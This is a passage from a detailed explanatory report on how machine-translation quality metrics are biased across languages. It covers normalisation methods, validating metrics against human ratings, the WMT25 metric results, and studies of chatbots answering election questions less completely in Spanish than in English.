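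The coefficient is poor for comparing metrics because it depends on where a scale has its zero. MetricX counts penalties, so good translations score close to zero, and dividing by a small mean produces a large percentage. Subtracting the same scores from 25 changes the coefficients to about 2.5% and 10.9%. The coefficient for xCOMET rises mostly because its mean drops from 80 to 34, while its standard deviation grows only from 8.0 to 9.8 points. Counted in errors, however, the bias of all four metrics is still at least as large as one serious mistake, even on translations that contain only one.

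The effect of an error on the score also differs between languages. Each additional error lowers COMET by an average of 5.4 points in French and 3.2 in Sinhala. If an update raises a system's COMET score by four points in both languages, the Sinhala output has probably improved more.

The translations may not be equally damaged in every language. In six languages, two reviewers had to approve every error, and they agreed on 96% to 98% of them, but Lao, Sinhala and Vietnamese had only one reviewer each. Reviewers accepted or rejected each error but did not rate its severity, so GPT-4o may have made milder errors in one language than in another. Milder errors could explain why one metric scores Sinhala high, but they could hardly explain why COMET ranks Sinhala first and xCOMET ranks it last. At least one of the two metrics must therefore be biased.

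The errors are also synthetic. The four types make up about 46% of the errors in existing MQM data and exclude errors of grammar, style and dialect. Apart from the added errors, each translation is identical to its reference, unlike real output. The bias may therefore be larger or smaller on real translations. In real MQM ratings for German and Russian, translations with similar penalties also got different scores, particularly from xCOMET.

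### Putting scores on one scale

The usual remedy is to restate each score relative to what is normal in its language. If μ is the mean score in that language and σ the standard deviation, or spread, then

z = (score − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose two translations into different languages are equally good. The first scores 0.90 in a language where the mean score is 0.85 and the spread is 0.05. The second scores 0.80 in a language where the mean is 0.70 and the spread is 0.10. The raw scores differ by 0.10, but z is (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ 0.05 = 1 for the first and (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ 0.10 = 1 for the second.

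*XQ-MEval* calculates μ and σ for each language from equal numbers of translations with zero to five errors. To test the method, it ranks ten artificial systems by average score. Each system mixes translations into all nine languages and has a known average quality. The paper measures agreement with the true order by Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

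| Metric | Ten systems, raw | Ten systems, normalised | Single translations, raw | Single translations, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| xCOMET | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| MetricX | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

All seven metrics in the test improved slightly. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and COMET put about one more pair in the right order. The test conditions were also favourable, because the means and spreads came from the same pool of translations as the artificial systems. On real WMT translations into German and Spanish, normalising the 2023 version of CometKiwi raised its correlation with the human ranking from 0.45 to 0.47. Neither language is low-resource, so normalisation has not yet been tested on real translations into the languages where the bias matters most.

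Normalisation can understate differences in quality when the metric is noisy. A metric's spread in a language, σ, comes partly from differences in quality and partly from noise. More noise makes σ larger, so dividing by it shrinks the real differences too. A system's shortfall in Lao could look smaller after normalisation simply because the metric is noisy in Lao.

### How normalisation can erase the gap

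The comparison depends on which texts μ and σ come from. In this invented example, a system averages 0.90 in a high-resource language and 0.65 in a low-resource one, and the metric has the same scales as before.

| | High-resource language | Low-resource language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's average score | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| z, with μ and σ from texts of known quality | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
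| z, with μ and σ from the system's own output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the system does better than the known texts in one language and worse in the other, so there is a real gap. The bottom row can never show this gap, because if μ is the average of the system's own scores, the system's average z is (μ − μ) ÷ σ = 0 in every language, however bad the writing. Normalising this way removes the language gap along with the scoring bias.

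Using several systems' output does not solve the problem. Suppose an unbiased metric gives three systems 85, 80 and 75 in French and 70, 55 and 40 in Yoruba. Standardising these scores with the three systems' mean and standard deviation in each language gives the best system a z-score of 1.22 in both languages and the worst −1.22 in both. The z-scores show no gap for either system, although the best scored 15 points lower in Yoruba than in French and the worst 35 points lower. They are fine for ranking systems within a language, which is why WMT25's organisers rescaled their automatic scores, but they cannot show that all the systems serve Yoruba speakers badly.

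The same thing can happen less visibly in a metric's training data. Li and colleagues normalised the human scores separately for each rater before training SSA-COMET. This is a sensible way to correct for strict and lenient raters, but each rater worked in only one African language, so normalising also removed differences in average score between languages. Even if the translations into Luo really were worse than those into Hausa, the metric was trained on scores with the same average for both. Developers of trained metrics therefore face an awkward choice between raw ratings, which reflect how strict each language's raters were, and normalised ratings, which hide any real difference in average quality between languages.

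### Texts of known quality

Texts of known quality avoid the problem because the mean and spread of their scores do not depend on the system under test. If the texts in both languages contain the same mixture of good and bad, a difference between their average scores can only come from the metric. The evaluator can then remove that difference without changing the gap in the system's own quality between the two languages.

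Zhou and colleagues' translated answers come close to this because the same answers appear in every language. Subtracting a separate fixed amount from each language's scores cut the difference in pass rates by 60.9% on average. The rest of the difference remained because the spread of scores also varies by language, and because some answers score relatively well in one language and relatively badly in another.

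*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make human ratings comparable for translation between English and 14 other languages. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how closely a translation matched the meaning of its source. All the raters knew English, so each also scored a shared set of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair consisted of a machine translation and a human one, and earlier raters had agreed on its score. If the average of the agreed scores was 3.0 and a rater's average was 3.2, the researchers deducted 0.2 from that rater's other scores.

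Translation from English into Hindi had the highest uncorrected score, 4.95. The Hindi raters were lenient on the shared set, so the score was corrected to 4.66, which put Hindi fourth, behind Bosnian, Portuguese and Arabic. Across all the languages, the correction raised the correlation between human scores and spBLEU from 0.797 to 0.854, but this is only mild support for it because spBLEU has language biases of its own. Licht and colleagues also judged the new order more plausible because it better matched the amount of training data, but evaluators should not choose a correction on that basis if they want to find out whether low-resource languages get worse translations.

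Their method assumes that a rater who scores pairs of English sentences generously is equally generous with English-Hindi pairs. They also tried adjusting scores so that human translations got the same average in every language, which helped less. This adjustment assumes that human translators are equally good in every language, and the Maasai scores at WMT25 show that this assumption can fail badly.

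### Changing only the script

*Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (Salvin and Hingmire, 2026) examined the writing system as a possible cause of the bias. It used translations from *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022), which collected seven versions of 200 FLORES sentences in each of five Indian languages. Language experts marked the errors, and a formula turned these into scores out of 25.

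Salvin and Hingmire used a program to rewrite the translations and references in Latin letters, leaving the English sources and human scores unchanged. They ran the 2022 version of COMET on both the original and the rewritten text. Changing the script does not change a translation's meaning, so any change in its score must come from the metric or from errors in the conversion.

| Language | Average human score (of 25) | COMET, original script | COMET, Latin letters | Correlation with raters, original | Correlation with raters, Latin |
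|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 21.5 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Malayalam | 21.1 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Hindi | 17.6 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Marathi | 17.1 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Tamil | 16.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The human averages cover the six systems that Sai and colleagues rated in all five languages. COMET scores depend on the script. One Malayalam sentence with a perfect human score fell from 94.4 to 56.2 on COMET when it was converted to Latin script. COMET's tokenizer splits words into more tokens in Latin script, 78% more in Tamil, and each token carries less information. BLEU uses no language model, and its scores agreed with the human ratings about as well in Latin script as in the original script.

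It is harder to establish how much of an ordinary COMET score comes from the script. Hindi and Marathi share a script, Devanagari, while the other three languages each have their own. Salvin and Hingmire found that the split between Devanagari and the other scripts accounted for 22.9% of the variation in COMET scores, but only 1.5% once all the text was in Latin letters. They attribute the 22.9% to script.

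That figure probably includes real differences in quality, since human raters also put Hindi and Marathi about four points below Gujarati and Malayalam. Gujarati had a further advantage, because one of the seven systems wrote gibberish in it, so Sai and colleagues had their experts rate the human references instead. The drop to 1.5% is also ambiguous, because COMET's scores matched the raters' less closely in every language after the conversion, and a metric that doesn't separate good text from bad very well will tend to give languages similar averages. Tamil is the best sign of bias in the table, since it has the lowest human score and nearly the highest COMET score, but the Tamil raters may just have been strict.

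### Does the script correction keep the real gap?

To make the scores comparable, Salvin and Hingmire put them into ten groups, one for each language in each script. Within a group of n scores, they replaced each score with the one at the same relative position in R, the combined list of all original-script scores:

new score = the value in R at position rank ÷ (n + 1)

The median Gujarati translation thus gets the same new score as the median Hindi one. Across all ten groups, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.300 to 0.399, but within each group it stayed the same. A correction that preserves the order of scores within a group cannot change the rank correlation there, so it cannot fix a metric that ranks the translations in a language badly.

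The correction has the same problem as the z-score, but to a greater degree, because it gives every language the same full distribution of scores as well as the same mean and spread. The gap between any two of the five languages is then zero, whatever the quality of the translations. Salvin and Hingmire acknowledge that their method would erase a real difference if the translations into one language were worse. For the same six systems, human scores averaged 21.5 for Gujarati and 17.1 for Marathi, which suggests that there was a real difference. This is uncertain because different experts rated the two languages, but a correction that requires equal quality should not rest on data that suggest unequal quality.

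The gain in correlation is also weak evidence about scores in ordinary use, because half of the scores used to calculate it were for text in Latin letters. In a test on half of the data, Salvin and Hingmire found that the uncorrected scores for the original scripts alone already had a correlation of 0.488 across the five languages. They do not report whether the correction improves on that.

The method is well suited to one comparison, between versions of the same text in different scripts. If the same Hindi translations appear in Devanagari and in Latin letters, their quality is equal by design, so forcing the two sets of scores to match removes only the effect of the script. The same would hold for Serbian text converted between Cyrillic and Latin.

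### Which comparisons are legitimate

| Comparison | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Two systems in the same language | The same texts and references, and a metric that agrees with raters in that language and that neither system was tuned to please |
| The order of several systems in Hausa and their order in French | The same conditions in each language |
| The size of a lead or an improvement in Hausa and in French | The cost of an error on the metric's scale in each language |
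| One system translating into English from Hausa and from French | An overlap metric and the same English references; the result concerns understanding only |
| One system writing in Hausa and in French | Texts of known quality in both languages, or raters who have scored a shared set |

Trained metrics are less safe than overlap metrics for comparing translations into English from different languages, even though all the output is in English. COMET reads the source text as well as the translation, so it could learn to score translations from some languages lower than others. In the WMT ratings it learned from, translations into English averaged 0.575 from Gujarati and 0.771 from Russian.

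An average over many languages can mislead, even when it is only used to compare two systems. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a single language with an unusual scale can distort the average. They suggest also reporting the number of languages in which one system beats the other, which does not require a common scale across languages.

An evaluator who needs the last comparison in the table can build a small version of *XQ-MEval*. For a hundred sentences in each language, one translator writes a second good translation, and native speakers put one, two or three agreed errors into it. The errors go into a second translation because a damaged copy of the reference would score higher than real output with the same errors. The evaluator scores these texts with the chosen metric and records the average for each number of errors. A system's Hausa and French scores can then each be read in terms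 of errors, such as "about as good as a translation with two errors".

If the metric barely separates Hausa translations with one error from those with three, it cannot measure the quality gap, and normalising the scores will not help. If it does separate them, evaluators can compare the system's raw score gap between languages with the gap between equally good texts in those languages. Translations with a single error differ by 28 xCOMET points between German and Lao, so a raw gap of that size between a system's German and Lao output is not evidence that it serves Lao speakers worse.

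## Checking a metric against human ratings in one language

A metric's Hausa scores are only useful if the metric can tell good Hausa from bad. Metric validation, also called meta-evaluation, tests this by comparing the metric's scores with human ratings of the same texts. The comparison has to use Hausa texts, since a metric that works in German may fail in Hausa. The 2026 survey of LLM judges found that researchers often validated their judges in one language and used them in another.

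### The procedure

1. Collect output from several systems, including weak ones, and add some human translations. The texts should resemble those that the metric will later score in subject and length.
2. Have two native speakers rate every text independently, without knowing which system wrote it.
3. Calculate how well the metric agrees with the average rating on single texts. It is best to compare different translations of the same source, because otherwise a metric gets credit just for knowing that some sources are harder to translate than others.
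4. Average the metric's scores and the ratings for each system, and compare the two rankings.
5. Calculate how well the two raters agree with each other, and use that as the yardstick for the metric.
6. Read the texts on which the metric and the raters differ most. A dozen examples may reveal a fault, such as high scores for the wrong dialect, that no correlation would explain.

Steps 3 and 4 can give very different answers, because random errors on single texts largely cancel in a system's average.

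Step 5 matters because raters' errors limit the correlation any metric can reach. If the correlation between two raters is ρ and their errors are independent, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate at √ρ with either rater and at √(2ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)) with their average. For ρ = 0.50, these limits are 0.71 and 0.82. For the Maasai raters at WMT25, whose agreement was 0.17, they are 0.41 and 0.54. A metric that reaches 0.40 against the average of two such raters may be quite good.

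The results then determine what the metric can be used for in that language:

| Result | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Agrees with raters on single texts about as well as they agree with each other | Finding individual texts that need repair |
| Ranks systems as raters do, but is weak on single texts | Comparing system averages |
| Agrees weakly with raters, but clearly better than chance | Reducing the number of ratings needed, by a method explained at the end of this section |
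| May agree no better than chance | None until there are more ratings |

### How many texts are enough

A correlation from a small sample is uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of texts, and convert both results back. For r = 0.30 and n = 100, z is 0.31 and the margin is 0.20. The limits of 0.11 and 0.51 convert back to correlations of 0.11 and 0.47.

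| Correlation | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 texts | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 400 texts | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 18 systems | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 5 systems | −0.28 to 0.99 |

With 100 rated texts, the metric could be anywhere from nearly useless to moderately good. The estimate in the last row is even less certain, since a correlation of 0.80 across five systems is compatible with no agreement between the metric and the human ratings. An evaluator can pay for more rated texts, but may not find more than five systems that write the language.

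Comparing two languages takes even more data. If a metric has a correlation of 0.45 in French and 0.30 in Hausa, the difference could easily be due to chance with 100 texts in each language, but probably isn't with 400. These calculations also assume that the texts are independent. Five translations of each of 20 sources give less information than one translation of each of 100 sources.

### Why the spread of quality matters

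Like agreement between raters, a metric's correlation with them depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose that a metric's score equals the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the quality of the texts has a standard deviation of σ, the correlation is

r = σ ÷ √(σ² + 15²).

For a metric of the same accuracy, this gives 0.32 when the texts are of similar quality (σ = 5) and 0.86 when they range from excellent to very bad (σ = 25).

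Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, found this effect in translations of Galen, a second-century Greek physician. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate ten passages from each of two works into English. *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work, already had two published translations, but nobody had translated *On the Composition of Drugs*, a recipe book, into English. Specialists scored the translations with a version of MQM that subtracts the penalties from 100 and adjusts for length.

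| | *On Mixtures* | *On the Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| Correlation with BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with chrF++ | 0.00 | 0.55 |

BERTScore uses word vectors to compare a translation with the reference, so "homes" can partly match "houses". Neither BERTScore nor any of the six other metrics in the study correlated significantly with the experts' ratings on *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. On the recipe book, BERTScore's correlation reached 0.85. Much of the spread there came from two passages full of rare minerals and plants, which all three models translated very badly.

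A metric can correlate highly with expert scores and still make large errors. When expert scores are predicted from a metric with a straight line, the usual error is the standard deviation of the expert scores times √(1 − r²). For BERTScore, that error is 4.8 points on *On Mixtures* and 13.8 on the recipe book, almost three times as large, even though the recipe book is where its correlation was high. COMET had a respectable correlation of 0.62 on the recipe book, yet it gave 73.3 to a translation that the experts had scored 0, only four points below its average of 77.3 for the eight less difficult passages.

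The study has only 30 translations per work, and each passage appears three times, so the exact correlations are uncertain. The specialists also settled their differences by discussion, which probably made the scores more accurate but makes it impossible to compare the metrics with the agreement between independent raters. Still, the contrast between the two works is too large to be due to sampling chance.

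### When every system is poor

The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. If raters give nearly every text in a language less than 10 out of 100, the differences between scores are small and mostly rating noise. Even a good metric would then correlate weakly with the ratings, so a low correlation doesn't show whether the metric works in that language.

Adding good texts widens the range of quality. Native speakers can translate some of the sources carefully, and other speakers can check the results. But the wider range can make a crude metric look excellent. Suppose that half of the texts have an average quality of 10 and the other half 90, with a standard deviation of 5 within each half. A metric that only separated the two halves would have a correlation of 0.99 with quality, although it would not distinguish one poor translation from another.

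A better check also includes texts of middling quality, such as good translations with a few deliberate errors, and a separate correlation for the poor texts. A metric that only separates good texts from useless ones could still show when systems in that language become usable, but not which of today's poor systems is best.

### The WMT25 evaluation of metrics

Lavie and colleagues ran the largest recent check, which covers 48 metrics and judges in the 16 language pairs that people rated at WMT25. They used two measures, one for the ranking of systems and one for single texts.

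For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. A statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value for each pair of systems, p_H, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better and near 1 if the second is. The same test on the metric's scores gives p_M. The measure is the average of

1 − |p_H − p_M|

over all pairs, so a metric does well if it is confident where the raters' scores are clear and unsure where they are not. For single texts, the measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source on which the metric and the rater agree, either about which is better or that they are equal. The organisers choose the margin within which two metric scores count as equal so that each metric does as well as possible.

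The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs with reference translations. YiSi-1 resembles BERTScore but gives rare words more weight. Neither metric is trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Ranking systems | Single texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a judge that runs on OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
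| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Control that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led on single texts. The control does not use the translation, so its 0.509 is roughly what a metric would score with no information about the systems. CometKiwi scored barely higher. The simple metrics' lead on single texts is small. YiSi-1 agreed with the raters on about two more pairs in a hundred than COMET did. Claude 4's low figure may come from giving the same round number to several translations, which produces ties where the raters saw a difference. TASER-Ref did well on both measures, so not all LLM judges have this weakness.

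Trained metrics had outperformed chrF in earlier years, and the organisers call the reversal surprising and say it needs further analysis. They caution that the source texts were unusually hard and long, that each language had fewer segments, and that the languages and translation quality varied more than before. chrF may also have benefited because the organisers used it to choose which texts people rated, and because some developers had tuned their systems to trained metrics. Excluding the systems that were probably tuned this way raises COMET's figure for ranking systems from 0.709 to 0.770 and hardly changes chrF's.

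Lavie and colleagues also found that a lead of 2.8 chrF points gives 80% confidence that raters' scores would show a significant difference too. A lead of 0.66 points is usually enough for the chrF difference itself to be statistically significant, so researchers can report a significant one-point improvement that raters would probably not confirm. Both thresholds come from data pooled across 14 language pairs, so they may be different for Bhojpuri.

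### Do low resources predict unreliable metrics?

If less data always made metrics less reliable, the WMT25 results would be worst in the languages with the least text. The table shows how well three metrics ranked systems translating from English, compared with the second of the two sets of human ratings.

| Target language | YiSi-1 | COMET (2022) | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
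| Icelandic | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Estonian | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Serbian | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Czech | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Ukrainian | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Maasai | no reference | no reference | 0.70 |

Apart from Maasai, the pattern is nearly reversed. YiSi-1 averages 0.87 across Bhojpuri, Icelandic, Estonian and Serbian, but 0.69 across Czech, Japanese, Ukrainian, Chinese and Russian. COMET and the judge also did better on the first group.

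This is little evidence that the metrics assess Bhojpuri better than Russian. Systems varied widely in quality in Bhojpuri and Icelandic, which makes them easy to rank, whereas the systems rated in Chinese were all fairly good. The quality of the references also varied, and raters ranked the human translations into Russian and Chinese only around the middle, among the systems. YiSi-1's average was 0.16 lower in language pairs with weak references than in those with strong ones, while the average for GPT-4.1, which does not use the reference, was only 0.03 lower.

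The result also depends on the raters. YiSi-1's result in Japanese is 0.84 against the first set of ratings instead of 0.73, even though the systems and metric scores are the same.

Every system is poor in Maasai. GEMBA-v2, a judge that runs on GPT-4.1 mini, ranked Maasai systems best against the first set of human ratings, scoring 0.68. Against the second set it scored 0.56, barely above the 0.55 of the control that does not use the translation. On single texts, most metrics scored the same 0.489 against the first set, and every metric scored 0.673 against the second. These figures are evidently the shares of pairs to which the rater gave equal scores. Most metrics could do no better than call every pair a tie, so the test gives almost no evidence of which ones can judge Maasai.

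The organisers also tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those with a human score below 10. The table gives F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that a metric flags with the share of the translations it flags that are catastrophic.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% | 13% |
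| Claude 4 as judge | 77% | 61% | 73% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% | 13% |
| Control that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

In Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi's F1 was 84%, only eight points above the control's 76%. About six in ten of those translations were catastrophic, so flagging all of them gives a high F1. The second rater's 98% shows how much the metrics missed. In Russian, catastrophic translations were rare, and even the two raters disagreed on which ones they were. The thresholds were set on the same data used to test the metrics, so all the metrics would probably do somewhat worse on new texts.

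Alastruey and colleagues found in their larger collection that resource level still matters for trained metrics. But it is too crude a guide to replace a check in the language itself, because the spread in quality, the references and the raters can easily matter more.

### Six Indian languages

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether more data means more reliable metrics. It compares 29 metrics with human ratings in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. For each language, three systems translated 150 FLORES-200 sentences and summarised 150 BBC news articles. Two native speakers then scored the translations for accuracy and fluency, and the summaries for four qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

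The metrics agreed with the raters less in Hindi than in Tamil and Telugu, although Hindi has the most digital text of the three. The human ratings may explain this. The two raters' translation scores correlated at 0.61 in Hindi, 0.72 in Tamil and 0.87 in Telugu, so a metric was less likely to correlate highly with the ratings in Hindi. Translations into Hindi also received the highest scores of the six languages. If most of them were good, their scores had a narrow spread, as in *On Mixtures*.

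LLM judges agreed best with the raters overall, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed most closely on both translations and summaries. The study supports this ranking of metrics better for single texts than for whole systems, because three systems per task are too few to test whether a metric can rank systems correctly.

Kulkarni and colleagues also looked at the effect of extreme ratings. They divided each rating's distance from the median by a measure of the typical distance and treated results above 3.5 as outliers. The translations had no outliers in Hindi, Tamil or Telugu but about 20 in Gujarati. In summaries, removing the outliers generally lowered the metrics' correlations with human ratings of faithfulness, so a few very bad summaries had made the metrics look more reliable than they were. Evaluators can check for this in minutes by calculating the correlation with and without the outliers.

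Two choices probably made the human ratings look more reliable than ordinary ones. The researchers removed the texts on which raters disagreed most, about 4% of the total. They also tested each rater on 20 examples, counting a score as correct if it was within one point of an expert average. This is lenient on a five-point scale, because a rater who always answered 3 would be correct on every example with an average between 2 and 4.

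### When there are no ratings at all

Developers sometimes have to assume that a metric validated in one language will work in another. Garland and Berger designed *Pterodactyl*, their judge for WMT26, with human ratings from only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German. They used the same prompt for all languages and acknowledge that this was extrapolation. They could not tell whether a newer model would judge Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian better than an older one, so they entered two versions of *Pterodactyl*, one of which used the newer model for those three languages.

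The WMT26 human ratings should help later developers because the organisers planned to use them to test metrics in all three languages. Even large languages can lack ratings, though, and the organisers removed English-to-Korean translation from the metrics task because they could not obtain human evaluations (WMT, 2026).

### Combining a few ratings with many scores

An evaluator who has some ratings does not have to choose between a biased metric and a small human sample. Prediction-powered evaluation uses the metric on many texts and human ratings on a random selection of them to correct it:

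corrected average = metric's average over all texts + average of (human rating − metric score) over the rated texts

Suppose a metric gives 2,000 Hausa texts an average score of 0.80. Human raters score 100 of them, and their ratings average 0.12 lower than the metric's scores for the same texts. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 texts is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The rated texts have to be a random sample of the 2,000. The deliberately varied sample used for validation is unsuitable because the metric's error on very bad texts may differ from its error on ordinary ones.

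The correction removes the metric's average error even if the metric is badly biased, but a poor metric saves few human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) therefore multiplies the metric's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. The estimate uses only the human ratings when λ = 0 and is the same as the formula above when λ = 1. The best weight depends on how closely the metric follows the human ratings, and the evaluator can estimate it from the rated texts.

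With a well-chosen weight and many unrated texts, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between metric and raters:

| Correlation | Ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 36 |
| 0.63 | 40% | 60 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 96 |

So if metrics are also weak in the languages where raters are hardest to find, the method saves the fewest human ratings there. In a language where the metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.30, scoring thousands of extra texts helps about as much as adding nine human ratings.

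Gao and colleagues apply the method to comparisons between two systems. For each text, they compute the difference between the two systems' scores, once with the raters' scores and once with the metric's, and then correlate the two sets of differences. They propose measuring a metric's usefulness by the average squared correlation over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means an evaluator needs about 40% fewer rated texts for an equally precise comparison.

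Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings, from which they repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated texts and 800 unrated ones. When they used only the GEMBA judge's scores, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The combined method brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone. Using MetricX scores narrowed the intervals much more than using BLEU scores.

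All six sets involve well-resourced languages such as German, Russian and Chinese, so the savings in Hausa or Maasai remain unknown. In simulations with few ratings, the standard significance test detected nonexistent differences more often than its nominal 5% rate. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of the differences to see what chance would produce, was more reliable. Having raters score both systems on the same texts also helps. In the English to Russian data, using different texts for each system nearly tripled the variance of the human comparison.

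To measure the quality gap between two languages, such as Hausa and French, an evaluator can collect human ratings for a random sample of texts in each language and use them to correct the metric's average for that language. This removes the metric's bias from both averages, but the measured gap will still be skewed if one group of raters is stricter than the other. To correct for that, both groups would also have to score a shared set of texts, as Licht and colleagues' raters did.

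## Fairness to users and how to report results

A ten-point gap in scores between two languages may mean that users of the lower-scoring language get a clumsy letter, or that they miss a voting deadline. To judge whether the gap is unfair, an evaluator needs to know how it affects users and which standard of fairness to apply.

### Election answers in Spanish and English

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the United States elections of November 2026. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask and compiled a full answer to each from official sources. Each chatbot answered every question once in each language with web search switched on, giving 900 answers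 per language. A language model flagged possible faults, and seven analysts then coded the answers.

| Answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at its core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

Most of the 16-point drop came from omissions. In Spanish, the chatbots left out deadlines, accepted forms of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, even though their answers were as long as the English ones. When asked whether people in a state could vote by mail, they gave complete answers 77% of the time in English, compared with 42% in Spanish. An evaluator who checked only whether the core of each answer was right would have found a gap of about 6 points instead of 16.

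A chatbot's English score did not reliably predict how far its score fell in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped from 89% to 82% and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, second best in English at 84%, also dropped more than 20 points. With 150 answers per language, the margin of error on each drop is around eight points. GPT-5.5's drop could therefore be chance, but the overall gap between English and Spanish is too large to be.

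De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the chatbots five leading questions per state that contained false or disputed claims. The chatbots refuted the claims about equally often in English (91%) and Spanish (89%), but they directed users to official sources in 81% of English answers and only 69% of Spanish ones.

The analysts re-read 300 answers side by side to see whether they had coded the two languages alike. They picked the questions where the codes differed most, so the check could catch a gap created by the coding but would probably miss one hidden by it. The ten states were also unusual, because the researchers chose them partly for recent changes in election law. The researchers tested five of the six chatbots through developers' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use.

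Spanish is one of the seven languages in Joshi and colleagues' highest resource class, so the study is not evidence about low-resource languages. Chatbots that omit deadlines in Spanish may well do worse in Navajo, but the study did not test that. It also did not measure how the answers affected voters, so we don't know how many people missed a deadline because of them.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) also reports significant gaps between English and Spanish, based on 151,872 answers from seven AI services. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* had already found a difference in accuracy around the 2024 election, when the outlet's partners put the same 25 questions to five models in both languages. When asked about voter fraud, Gemini began its English answer by explaining that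 fraud was incredibly rare, while its Spanish answer listed ways to root it out.

### Health, public services and cost

The evidence on health and public services is much thinner. In *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, an essay from the United Nations Development Programme and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that refugees and migrants often rely on AI translation for healthcare, legal matters and work. They mention that the organisation Migrasia has linked unreliable and expensive tools to the exploitation of migrant workers. But they give no error rates or number of cases, so readers cannot tell how often a bad translation caused the harm.

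They also describe how answers could go wrong. Models tend to retrieve documents in the language of the question, and a low-resource language may have only a few, possibly unreliable ones. This seems plausible for a question about a local clinic. De la Fuente and colleagues saw no such effect on the kinds of sources cited in Spanish, but American election offices publish a lot in Spanish.

The World Bank likewise warns that AI is often too inaccurate to be useful where information is hardest to get. This is a prediction based on how little web text many languages have. Researchers could test it directly by copying the election study. They would write 15 questions that patients ask, have clinicians agree on what a complete answer must contain, and pay speakers of both languages to code the answers.

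The higher price is better documented, as the token counts in the first section showed. Song and colleagues estimate that using AI in some languages costs up to five times as much as in English. They call paying more for worse answers a "double tax".

A lack of documented harm is weak evidence that there is none. Song and colleagues report that developers still cannot systematically test safety in most low-resource languages. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) found that a large gap in both ability and safety remained between a small group of dominant languages and the rest. According to a 2023 survey, *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, researchers had done too little to document the harms of unfair text generation. That criticism still seems justified for health and public services.

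### Machine text on a small language's web

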